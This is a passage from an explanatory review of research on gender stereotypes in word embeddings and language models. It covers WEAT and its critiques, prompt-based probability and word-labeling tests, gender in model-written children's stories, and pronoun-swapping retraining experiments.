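A related test measured how strongly 50 occupations were associated with female words and compared this with the percentage of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.90, so women's share of the jobs accounted for about 81% of the variation in the associations. In 2018, Garg and colleagues found that it accounted for only about half, using a different embedding and different occupations. Caliskan and colleagues kept only occupations they could reduce to one word, such as "engineer" for "chemical engineer", which may have strengthened the correlation by leaving out unusual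 jobs.

### What direct counts can find

Caliskan and colleagues thought embeddings did much better than direct counts, and they mention earlier pilot work on similar tests in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results. Apsel and Jones tested this by running the ten original WEATs without an embedding. Three of those tests are about gender, and the rest cover subjects such as race, age, and flowers and insects. They used 67.2 million words of web text, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount used to train the GloVe embedding.

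They kept the effect size formula but replaced cosine similarity with two other measures. For first-order co-occurrence, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI) within five words on either side, with negative values set to zero. For second-order co-occurrence, they listed the words with the highest PMI for each of the two words being compared, then added up the PMI values of the words on both lists.

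Nine of the ten associations were statistically significant in the first-order data and five in the second-order data. The gender results were:

| Association | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Names with career and family | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Gendered words with mathematics and the arts | 1.20 | 0.45 (not significant) |
| Gendered words with science and the arts | 1.33 | 0.25 (not significant) |

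Unlike raw probabilities, PMI adjusts for how common each word is, which may be why Apsel and Jones found strong associations where the pilot work had not. Simple counting would therefore have been enough to detect all three gender associations. The second-order results are less conclusive. The mathematics and science tests each had only 16 target words, so they could easily miss a moderate association, and a different way of measuring shared neighbours might give different results.

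Apsel and Jones also examined the associations behind each effect size. In the first-order data, men's names were equally associated with career words and family words. Compared with men's names, women's names were less associated with career words and more associated with family words. The whole effect therefore came from women's names, so "men are associated with careers" would be a poor summary of it.

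The mathematics test had a similar complication. Both male and female words were more strongly associated with the arts than with mathematics, and the WEAT result came from a wider gap for female words. A WEAT effect size subtracts one difference from another, so it can't show the direction or size of either gap. For actions, it would be better to report the associations with men and with women separately before subtracting.

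### "People" and verbs lean male

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found the same asymmetry in a larger corpus. They mainly asked whether words for people in general, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", are used more like words for men or words for women. They compared 30 such words with 36 words for men and 38 for women, in an embedding trained on more than 630 billion words from the web.

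The words for people were closer to the words for men, with an effect size of 0.465. This is an ordinary standardized difference, so it isn't on the same scale as the WEAT figures. The generic use of "he" and "man" doesn't seem to explain the result, which was similar when the researchers removed such words from their list. It was also similar in GloVe vectors and in an embedding trained on medical text.

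They then tested 252 verbs that can describe what people do or what others do to them, such as "love" and "annoy". These too were closer to the words for men, with an effect size of 0.264. An earlier study had labeled some of these verbs by whether they were associated more with women or men on Wikipedia. Words for women were much closer to the verbs associated with women, such as "giggle", than to those associated with men, such as "kill". Words for men were not significantly closer to either group.

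Bailey and colleagues suggest that men serve as the default person, so words for men suit anything a person might do, while words for women suit a narrower set of actions. If so, an action can have a masculine score even if no stereotype links it to men. For example, "appoint" might be closer to the male words because people expect men to do the appointing, or just because appointing is something people do.

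Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found a male lean in verbs in a much larger study, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. They scored about 103,000 English words and phrases for gender in 12 models, from word2vec and GloVe to recent embedding models from OpenAI and Alibaba. They built the gender direction from five pairs of words, including "he" and "she", and averaged the results across the models.

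| Type of term | Number | Average lean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 6,198 | 0.18 male |
| Nouns for things | 6,524 | 0.12 female |
| Verb phrases | 12,601 | 0.39 male |
| Noun phrases for things | 21,234 | 0.21 female |

Verbs leaned male in all 12 models. Guilbeault and Desikan connect this with the stereotype that men are more active, and with a broader pattern in which abstract terms lean male and concrete ones lean female. Among verbs for communicating, for example, "justify" and "condone" were at the male and abstract end, while "whisper" was at the female and concrete end. But abstractness can't fully explain why verbs leaned male, because adjectives are also abstract and did not.

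The result for verb phrases is especially relevant here because actions are verb phrases. It also depends on how a model represents a phrase. The older embeddings have vectors for some phrases, and for the rest the researchers averaged the vectors of the separate words. With this method, the vector for "become" would make up half of both "become nurse" and "become king", so any gender association in "become" would affect both phrases.

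### Choosing a neutral point for actions

Calling an action masculine requires first deciding what score counts as neutral. Zero on the gender direction isn't a safe dividing line for actions, because it depends on the words that define the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that both "female" and "male" fell on the female side of zero in their embedding, though "female" was further along. They guessed that phrases like "male nurse" might be responsible.

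Guilbeault and Desikan's published figures use a different zero. Before averaging the models, they rescaled each model's scores so that their average was zero. Their figure of 0.39 therefore means that verb phrases lean male compared with other terms, not that they are closer to "he" than to "she". An action that scored 0.2 would be more masculine than the average term but less masculine than the average verb phrase.

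| Neutral point | What a score of zero means | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on the gender direction | equally similar to the male and female ends of the line | changes with the words that define the line |
| Average of all terms | as masculine as the average word or phrase | makes actions look masculine partly because they contain verbs |
| Average of all actions | as masculine as the average action | hides any male lean that actions have as a group |
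| Average of actions that people rate as neutral | similar to actions that people don't associate with either gender | needs human ratings |

Herdağdelen and Baroni's formula and log odds ratios already use a version of the third option, which cancels out a general male lean in how people write about actions. Scoring the same actions with an embedding and treating zero on the gender direction as neutral removes this adjustment, and that alone could produce more masculine labels.

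The last option is best for predicting stereotypes because it bases the neutral point on what people consider neutral. The 2011 ratings include 61 actions with an average of exactly zero, which is enough for a rough estimate. A better set would have more ratings per action. Moving the neutral point can change the accuracy a lot, but it doesn't affect the AUC.

### The effect of word frequency

A word's position in an embedding should depend on the words around it, not on how common it is. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested this with the English Wikipedia. They found that common words tended to lean male in both word2vec and GloVe, while rare words leaned female in GloVe. This pattern might have reflected Wikipedia's content, so they made five copies of the text with all the words in random order, which kept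 each word's frequency the same but made its neighbours random.

Any remaining gender association had to come from the method, and the pattern was still there. In both kinds of embedding, words that occurred more than about 10,000 times were clearly more associated with men. The researchers think this happens because male words are more common than female ones. "He" appears 11.8 million times in their copy of Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million. Embeddings record some information about frequency along with meaning, so a common word can be near "he" partly because both are common.

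They also calculated the difference between each word's PMI with the male words and its PMI with the female words. This measure had no clear relationship with word frequency in either the real or the shuffled text, although it leaned slightly male throughout. Its main weakness is that it uses only first-order co-occurrence.

In the 2011 scores, frequency magnified any gender lean an action had, whereas an embedding can make common words seem more male even if they have no gender lean. This would affect many actions, because verbs such as "go", "make" and "take" are among the most common words in English.

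It might also account for some of the male lean that Guilbeault and Desikan found in verbs, because their average of 0.18 for verbs is not adjusted for frequency. They did adjust for frequency when they compared gender with abstractness, and for single words this made almost no difference. The study by Bailey and colleagues is less open to this objection, because words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in their corpus.

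### Are the tests themselves flawed?

In the best-known criticism of WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the test systematically overestimates bias. Their first argument is that cosine similarity divides by the length of word vectors, which tends to be greater for common words in word2vec and GloVe.

For example, suppose "door" has the same product, 3, with both "he" and "she", so it is unbiased by their definition. If the vectors for "door", "he" and "she" have lengths 2, 6 and 5, the cosine is 3/12 = 0.25 with "he" and 3/10 = 0.30 with "she". WEAT would score "door" as slightly feminine, only because "he" is more common. If both products were −3, it would score "door" as slightly masculine.

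This seems to matter more for gender in practice than Ethayarajh and colleagues thought. They reasoned that pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora, but in the Wikipedia counts "man" was almost twice as common as "woman", and "he" was more than three times as common as "she".

Second, they argue that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing the right words. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. They found that "door" was more masculine than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more feminine when they were "man" and "woman". They described both results as highly significant, with a *p*-value of 0.

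That *p*-value is weaker evidence than it looks. Two words can be arranged in only two ways, and the formula counts only arrangements with a larger difference than the real one, so it must give either 0 or 0.5. Many statisticians would also count the real arrangement, which turns the 0 into 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues had also said that WEAT was for comparing sets of words, not single pairs. The example therefore shows that WEAT fails when researchers use it in a way its designers had ruled out, but not that the original results, with eight words on each side, were wrong.

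Longer lists don't fully remove the problem. Apsel and Jones ran two tests on the same Black and white American names, one with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and the other with eight of each. In the second-order data, the effect size was 0.54 with the longer lists and −0.18 with the shorter ones, and neither was significant. Researchers can at least check how much their results depend on particular words. Bailey and colleagues repeated their analyses, leaving out one word at a time, and got similar results. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) repeatedly drew random samples from its word lists and recalculated the scores for each.

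Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the inner product of a word's vector and a gender direction like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used, without first scaling the word's vector to length 1. This avoids dividing by the lengths of the vectors for "he" and "she". With RIPA, they found that word2vec on average made most words no more gendered than they were in the training text, but strengthened the gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse".

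*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* cites the criticism as a reason to treat WEAT results with caution. That is fair, but "systematically overestimates" is a stronger claim than the proof supports. The proof shows that WEAT can find an association where there is none, assuming an embedding that reproduces its table perfectly, which no real embedding does. It doesn't show that a typical result is too high, or by how much.

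WEAT has remained popular anyway. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) described RIPA as more robust in theory but used WEAT because most other researchers did. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) listed versions of WEAT for sentences and images, and proposed a correction for embeddings in which many vectors point in similar directions.

The 2020 study found that such scores did not correlate with bias in the programs that used the embeddings. Researchers first used WEAT to show that text contains human-like associations, and only later to predict how a program would behave. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job advertisements with two recent embedding models, and found that wording about independence and leadership was closer to male words than wording about cooperation was. Because the hiring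 decisions it studied came from separate chat models, it treats the WEAT results only as indirect evidence about those models.

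## Asking language models which stereotypes they have learned

A language model's output, unlike a word's position in an embedding, depends on the whole prompt (the text a user gives it), so the result can change with how the researcher asks the question.

Suppose the action is "mow lawn". A researcher could give a model the sentence "Someone mowed the lawn." and compare the probabilities of "He" and "She" as the next word. The researcher could also ask the model for the person's likely gender, or have it write a thousand stories in which somebody mows a lawn and count how often that person is a man.

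| Method | Access it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" | the model's probabilities for the next word | a model may favour "he" after almost any sentence; chat models may give both pronouns almost no probability |
| Ask for a completion or an answer | the ability to send prompts | a refusal or "can't tell" may hide an association; small changes in wording can change the answer |
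| Let the model write, then count | the ability to send thousands of prompts, and a program to analyse the text | the program may misread the stories; counting characters doesn't reveal what they do |

Comparing probabilities is the most sensitive method. If mentioning a lawn lowers the probability of "She" from 35% to 30%, a researcher can see the change from one prompt, but might need hundreds of written answers to detect it. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, so most of this work uses open models. The method also needs a control sentence, such as "Someone was at home.", to separate the effect of mentioning the lawn from the model's general tendency to predict "he".

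Questions and stories work with any chatbot. But developers train chatbots to avoid stereotyped answers, so the answer to a direct question may reflect that training more than what the model learned from text.

### Where the test questions come from

Early researchers often tested models on stereotypes they had thought of themselves or had paid people to write down. In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) instead typed the beginnings of questions such as "Why are comedians so" into search engines and collected the suggested endings. These suggestions are based on what other people have searched for, and people may be more candid when searching than when talking to a researcher.

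After cleaning the data, they had about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 groups. Of these, 713 concerned professions, 412 race, 396 countries and only 198 gender. Google had switched off suggestions for groups that are often targets of abuse, so they also used Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. None of the three offered any stereotypes of gay, lesbian or transgender people. The list therefore reflects the companies' filters as well as the public's beliefs.

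The researchers then had five kinds of early language model, including BERT, fill in the blank in the same questions. To find out whether "strict" is specific to parents, they compared its probability when the question names parents with its probability when the group is also blank:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{strict}\mid\text{Why are parents so \_\_\_?})}{P(\text{strict}\mid\text{Why are \_\_\_ so \_\_\_?})}$$

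This adjustment is close to PMI, but uses a model's probabilities instead of counts. It ranks words lower if they would fit any group. For "Why are old people so bad with", one model's top predictions were memory, math, money and children. After the adjustment, they were memory, alcohol, technology and dates.

Choenni and colleagues measured how many of the search engines' stereotypes appeared among each model's top guesses. Most models did best on stereotypes of countries. Models trained on many languages did relatively badly on gender and age, perhaps because stereotypes from different cultures weakened each other. Success on this test doesn't mean that a model would bring up the stereotype unprompted, because the model has to put something in the blank and the question is worded as if old people are bad with something.

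Search suggestions also can't show how widely people hold a stereotype. For *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) asked people in the United States directly, having them rate groups such as teenagers, veterans and mechanics on 16 scales, including powerless to powerful and cold to warm. To make honest answers easier, the researchers asked how American society views each group, rather than what the participants themselves thought. The 2011 raters only had to call an action masculine or feminine, so it is unclear whether they gave their own view or society's.

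The researchers compared these ratings with associations in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, using three measures. A new measure calculates how much the model's last layer would have to change for a word such as "powerful" to become its top prediction after the name of a group. This measure matched people's ratings best, though only moderately. It also requires the most access to the model, because it uses the model's internal numbers as well as its probabilities.

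*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out that two standard surveys of stereotypes left out non-binary people, lesbians and bisexuals. It reports a new survey in which people and language models answered the same questions about warmth and competence.

### Walking past a cosmetics store

If a model predicts that the person in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" is a woman, the prediction may be a sensible inference, since most of the store's customers are probably women, or just a response to the word "cosmetics". *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) separates these explanations by changing what the person does, for example to walking past the store, which anyone might do.

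The researchers started from an odd tendency of language models called semantic leakage. Given "He likes yellow. He works as", a model may continue with "a school bus driver". One explanation is that the model builds a profile of the man in which liking yellow fits with driving a yellow bus. To test this, the researchers used prompts that gave the preference to a different person, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They checked whether the model's answer was closer in meaning to koalas than its answer to the same prompt without the first sentence. By chance, this would happen half the time.

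Leakage happened more than half the time in all nine models tested. Four of the nine leaked more when the sentences were about different people than when they were about the same person. Henry's fondness for koalas can't be part of a profile of Michael, so the presence of the word "koalas" must be enough to cause at least some of the leakage.

The gender experiment used 124 concepts, including stores, jobs, hobbies, sports and school subjects, which the researchers had labeled as female or male. (An embedding gave the same label in every case.) Each concept appeared in direct sentences, in which the person does something with it, and in indirect ones, in which the person only comes across it:

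| Type of concept | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. |
| Job | Someone works as a nurse. | Someone read a news story about a nurse. |
| Activity | Someone enjoys knitting. | Someone got a spam email about knitting. |
| Sport | Someone joined the local rugby club last year. | Someone drove past the town's rugby club. |

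Each sentence had a control, such as "Someone shopped at some store" or "Someone was walking down the street".

For four base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of female words such as "She" and male words such as "He" straight after the sentence. They calculated how far the concept moved the log odds from the control:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}\bigg|_{\text{concept}}-\;\log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}\bigg|_{\text{control}}$$

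For male concepts, the researchers reversed the sign so that a positive number always means a move towards the stereotype. The average over all the concepts was 0.81 for direct sentences, which describe engaging with something, and 0.66 for indirect ones, which describe simply encountering it. Encountering something therefore had 81% of the effect of engaging with it.

For example, suppose a model gives "He" twice the probability of "She" after a control sentence. A female concept with the average direct effect would make "She" slightly more probable than "He", and one with the average indirect effect would make them almost equally probable.

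The researchers also had all nine models write an answer, either by completing "The gender of the person is likely" or by responding to a question. With female concepts in the background, 34.8% of the answers were female, compared with 14.2% for the controls. Across all concepts, the indirect effect on written answers was 73% of the direct effect.

The 81% hides a difference between female and male concepts. Averaging the published figures for the four base models separately gives this:

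| | Direct | Indirect | Indirect as a share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female concepts | 1.25 | 0.91 | 73% |
| Male concepts | 0.38 | 0.40 | 106% |

Driving past a rugby club should not be better evidence that someone is a man than playing for it, so the controls may be distorting the results. Neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the models slightly towards "She" in most cases, by as much as 0.48 for direct sentences in one model. This kind of shift makes female concepts look stronger than they are and male ones weaker. It largely cancels out when the two are averaged, so the overall 81% is more reliable than the figures in this table.

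Some indirect sentences also contain a little evidence about gender. People tend to have friends of their own gender, so "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse" makes it somewhat more likely that the speaker is a woman. Advertisers choose who sees an online ad for cosmetics, and a reader may assume that a writer mentions a cosmetics store for a reason. Chen and colleagues didn't test the sentences on people, who might also have answered "female" more often than the facts justify.

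These objections don't apply well to a spam email about knitting or a bus stop in front of a nail salon. Indirect sentences moved the base models towards the stereotype for 119 of the 124 concepts, so association seems to account for most of the direct effect as well. If association contributes equally to direct and indirect sentences, inference from what the person did accounts for only about a fifth of the direct effect on the odds and about a quarter of the effect on written answers.

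This makes it harder to tell what a model has learned about actions. If "She" becomes more probable after "Someone became a nurse", most of the increase could come from the word "nurse", regardless of who the nurse is. A better measure of the action would subtract the increase after "Someone read a news story about a nurse". The 2011 rule of taking the nearest name had a similar weakness.

Eight of the nine models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The prompts were only a sentence or two long. In a longer text, a passing mention of a cosmetics store would be just one of many clues.

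### Testing models that give the right answers

Recent chatbots usually reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard set of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, and it correctly said so 98% of the time. But people who sincerely reject stereotypes can still show them on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words. The researchers therefore designed a version of the test for chatbots.

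The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels beside each. In one test, the words were school subjects and the labels were "girl" and "boy". GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of the seven sciences. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

$$\frac{5}{7}+\frac{5}{7}-1=0.43$$

A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1, one that ignored it would score about 0, and one that always reversed it would score −1.

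Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed 19 of them. Associations with race were the strongest, while those linking women with home, the humanities and powerlessness were moderate. Contrary to the usual prejudice, the models linked gay people to more positive words. Larger models tended to have higher scores.

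Forcing the model to choose a label makes the score less informative, because a model that nearly always writes the more probable label could score close to 1 with only a slight preference. The score measures how consistently a model follows a stereotype, not how strong the association is.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, wanted a measure closer to the reaction times in the original test. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the researchers counted the tokens in those steps. They told a model either to sort men under "career" and women under "family" or to do the reverse, then gave it a name such as Steve. The instructions gave the model the right answer, so the researchers were interested only in how much it reasoned.

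Four of the five models used more tokens for the counter-stereotypical rule in all three gender tests. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the increase averaged 53% over all ten tests, which also covered race, age, illness and non-social subjects. But all five models also used more tokens when they had to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant. The models therefore seem to reason longer about any unusual pairing, so the extra tokens don't imply a bias against women having careers.

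The fifth model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the opposite on the gender tests, using more tokens for the stereotypical rule. Its reasoning often included discussion of bias, and the initials of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) appeared in about 16% of cases. The researchers think its safety training is the likely cause, but they couldn't fully explain the pattern because the initials appeared more often under the counter-stereotypical rule, where the model used fewer tokens.

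A model that can recognize a test may also be able to correct its answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word-labeling test to models with and without reasoning. These are the average scores for 15 stereotypes:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
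| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores by more than two-thirds for OpenAI and Claude and made no significant difference for the other two. The OpenAI result is less reliable because it compares two different models, which may differ in more than reasoning, while for Claude the researchers only changed a setting. Across all the models, the scores for linking gender with career were among those that fell most.

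They then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Restore" and "cause" are both fairly neutral, but people usually write about restoring peace and causing damage. The models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning didn't significantly change this. If reasoning weakened word associations in general, these should have weakened too. It seems more likely that reasoning lets some models apply what developers have taught them about stereotypes. Apsel and Jones warn that such models might be less biased in general, or might just do better on this test.

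### Does a word association predict what a model does?

One objection is that a model might write "girl" beside "literature" when forced to choose and still treat men and women equally in everything people use it for. The 2020 study that compared embedding scores with the behaviour of programs built on the embeddings supports this objection, because it found no correlation.

Bai and colleagues tried to answer this question by also giving the models decisions to make. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give the management workshop to Ben. Across the 21 stereotypes, the models' decisions were biased on average, though less strongly than their word associations.

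For GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, one after the other, so having just written "Ben" beside "management" might have led the model to give Ben the workshop for consistency. They also point out that they designed the decisions to match the word lists, which makes a link between the two more likely.

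GPT-4 was much less biased when the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no. It nearly always agreed that a female student should study science, and always agreed that she should study humanities. A stereotype has more influence when a model must divide two things between two people. This also happens in real use, for example when a manager asks for help assigning tasks.

The objection is therefore partly right. Word tests are good at showing that a model has learned an association, but they're a poor guide to how much that association will matter in other tasks. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lum and colleagues that found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and bias in longer writing, including bedtime stories. Researchers need to read a model's stories to find out how it writes about men and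 women in them.

### Male bears and neutral birds

Parents already use chatbots to write stories for their children, so stories test a real use of models. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says, for example, "I must go to the river." The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt gave no hint of its gender. They collected 23,800 continuations and recorded the pronouns used for the animal.

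| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

The human figures come from an earlier survey of 1,327 people, mostly readers of a data journalism site. When the models did give an animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for people, and only 8 of the models' 3,400 bears were female.

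Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but that compares people's stories, which were all set at a river, with the models' stories in all four settings. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, so people still wrote female animals nearly five times as often. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in that setting (31.6%). They mostly called an animal "it" or repeated its name.

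Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that developers use neutral language to avoid bias. This is plausible, but "it" is also the ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the stories people wrote were neutral too. Deliberate neutrality also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.1 wrote more male animals than the older GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't test Walsh's explanation on most of the models because companies don't publish how they train them.

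The setting made surprisingly little difference. The researchers chose a kitchen partly because people associate it with women, yet only 1.8% of the animals in kitchen stories were female, a smaller share than at the river or on the farm. A kitchen should have produced more female animals if background associations always worked as they did for the cosmetics store. Perhaps the association with kitchens is too weak to overcome the tendency to make animals male or neutral, or doesn't extend to pigs and bears.

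### A default gender and a stereotype are different things

The animal stories mainly measure which gender a model chooses when nothing in the prompt suggests one. A model could make almost every character male without having any stereotypes about what men do. To find a stereotype, researchers have to change something in the prompt and see whether the proportion of male characters changes.

For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected about 148,000 simple children's stories from five models. They sometimes asked only for a story and sometimes for one that included traits such as empathy or assertiveness, which psychologists have linked with women or men. They then counted male and female names and other gendered words in each story.

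When the prompt contained no trait, males received between 69% and 73% of the gendered words in stories by four of the five models. The smallest model was close to even and wrote the worst stories. In the four larger models, adding one stereotypically male trait raised the male share to about three-quarters, while adding one stereotypically female trait lowered it to between 58% and 67%, still a majority.

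This count covers the whole story, so it can't show which character has the trait. A story about empathy might have a kind girl, or a boy who learns to be kind to his sister.

Separating the default from the stereotype also helps interpret results that seem to contradict the stereotype. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave OpenAI's models 40 phrases supposedly written by schoolchildren, half with masculine stereotypes and half with feminine ones, and asked who might have written them. The models attributed masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys. The researchers suggest that the models reflect a society that has put more effort into bringing women into traditionally male roles than men into traditionally female ones.

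A model can produce such a result without having lost or reversed the stereotype. Suppose it names a girl as the writer of 19 of the 20 feminine phrases and 12 of the 20 masculine ones (both numbers are invented). It has then attributed 12 masculine phrases to girls and only one feminine phrase to a boy, which is the kind of imbalance that Fulgu and Capraro found. Yet it names a boy eight times as often for masculine phrases as for feminine ones. Its default has shifted towards girls, but it still associates football with boys.

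Models' stories about people at work fit this pattern, with a surplus of women overall, although carpenters and mechanics stayed male. Finkley and colleagues cite research by Spillner on ChatGPT, which found too many women even in some fields seen as male. So models can default to women for workers and to males for animals and characters in children's stories. One possible reason is that critics have complained for years about sexist stories of doctors and nurses, and developers have responded, but few people had checked the gender of animal characters such as bears.

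### Stories for sons and daughters

Models also write different stories depending on who will hear them. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, without mentioning the child's interests. They varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin, and analysed 62,873 stories from 16 models. They used published word lists to count words for agency (acting and achieving), communion (warmth and relationships) and several narrower categories.

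| Type of word | Stories for sons compared with stories for daughters |
|---|---|
| Agency | 8.5% more frequent |
| Communion | 6.7% less frequent |
| Assertiveness | 18.9% more frequent |
| Ability | 13.0% more frequent |
| Sociability | 14.4% less frequent |
| Family | 3.7% less frequent |

The differences were modest, but agency words were more frequent and communion words less frequent in stories for sons across every type of storyteller and all 35 countries when the researchers pooled the models. Career words were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons, but this result deserves little weight because the researchers found only 320 career words in the entire collection of bedtime stories.

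They then checked whether readers noticed the same differences. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son, and their judgments agreed well. The difference in word counts correlated with these judgments at 0.67 for communion, but only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability. The last three correlations were not clearly different from zero.

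With only 50 pairs, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the readers' judgments give little support to the claim that sons get stories with more capable or more active characters. A word list counts "strong" whether it describes the hero or the wind. It also misses a girl who climbs a mountain if the story never calls her brave. The researchers accept this and present their results as differences in vocabulary, which may not be differences in what the characters do.

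In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts as workers in India with an assigned job and, usually, an assigned gender and personality. They used embeddings instead of word lists to score each sentence by whether it was closer to stereotypically male or stereotypically female language, and gave each text the score of its most extreme sentence. Texts by manipulative, narcissistic or callous characters tended to be more stereotyped than texts by characters with more desirable traits.

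Part of this may come from how they measured it. They treated words such as "assertive" and "dominates" as male language, but these words would suit a narcissist of any gender. Three people compared some of the texts in pairs and found the one with a personality more stereotyped than the neutral one in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. That supports the claim that adding a personality can make a text more stereotyped, but it doesn't show that the score distinguishes a stereotype about men from an unpleasant character.

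These four story studies counted pronouns, names or types of word, or compared whole sentences. None recorded which character performs which action. Researchers could use the kind of parser already used on novels to identify who mows the lawn in these stories and who becomes a nurse. They could then score the actions with log odds, as they would for text by people, and compare the results with human ratings.

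## Tracing a model's associations to its training text

A language model that nearly always writes nurses as women may have learned to do so because "nurse" and "she" often appear together in its training text. Some developers publish this text, so researchers can count how often each profession appears with "she" and check whether the model treats the professions with the highest counts as female. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the model learned the association from these pairings.

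Pronouns occur alongside other clues to gender, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Text that uses "she" near "nurse" also uses women's names, "mother" and "her husband" near it, and describes nurses in much the same way as midwives. A model could learn the association from any of these, just as an embedding can place "phlebotomist" near "she" when the two never appear together. The pronoun count would still match the model's behaviour, because it is correlated with the other clues.

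Researchers can separate the effect of pronouns from that of the rest of the training text by changing only the pronouns, training the model again and checking whether it behaves differently. If it does, the pronouns were at least part of the cause.

### Swapping the pronouns

Training a large model from scratch for every experiment would cost too much, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, restarted from checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saves partway through training. They used versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues had used a similar method in 2023 to link pronouns to gender bias in Pythia, a family of open models.

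They measured bias with WinoBias, which tests whether a model connects a pronoun with the right person. In the made-up sentence "The carpenter paid the secretary because she had finished the filing," "she" refers to the secretary, and "he" would too. A model that does better with "she" than with "he" is relying partly on a stereotype about secretaries.

The researchers chose test items on which the model showed bias at a particular checkpoint, keeping bias towards men separate from bias towards women. They then searched the text the model had read just before that checkpoint for documents that named the professions in those items, and swapped the stereotyped pronouns. Finally, they went back to the earlier checkpoint, trained the model on the edited text and tested it again. They left the rest of the text and the order of the documents unchanged.

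| Bias to reduce | Model size | Training steps repeated | Test items | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards men | 1 billion | 5,500 to 6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Towards men | 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Towards women | 1 billion | 5,500 to 6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Towards women | 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

They trained each version three times. Repeating the same stretch of training on identical text produced slightly different models, which they attributed to how the work is split across many processors. A fall in bias is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs.

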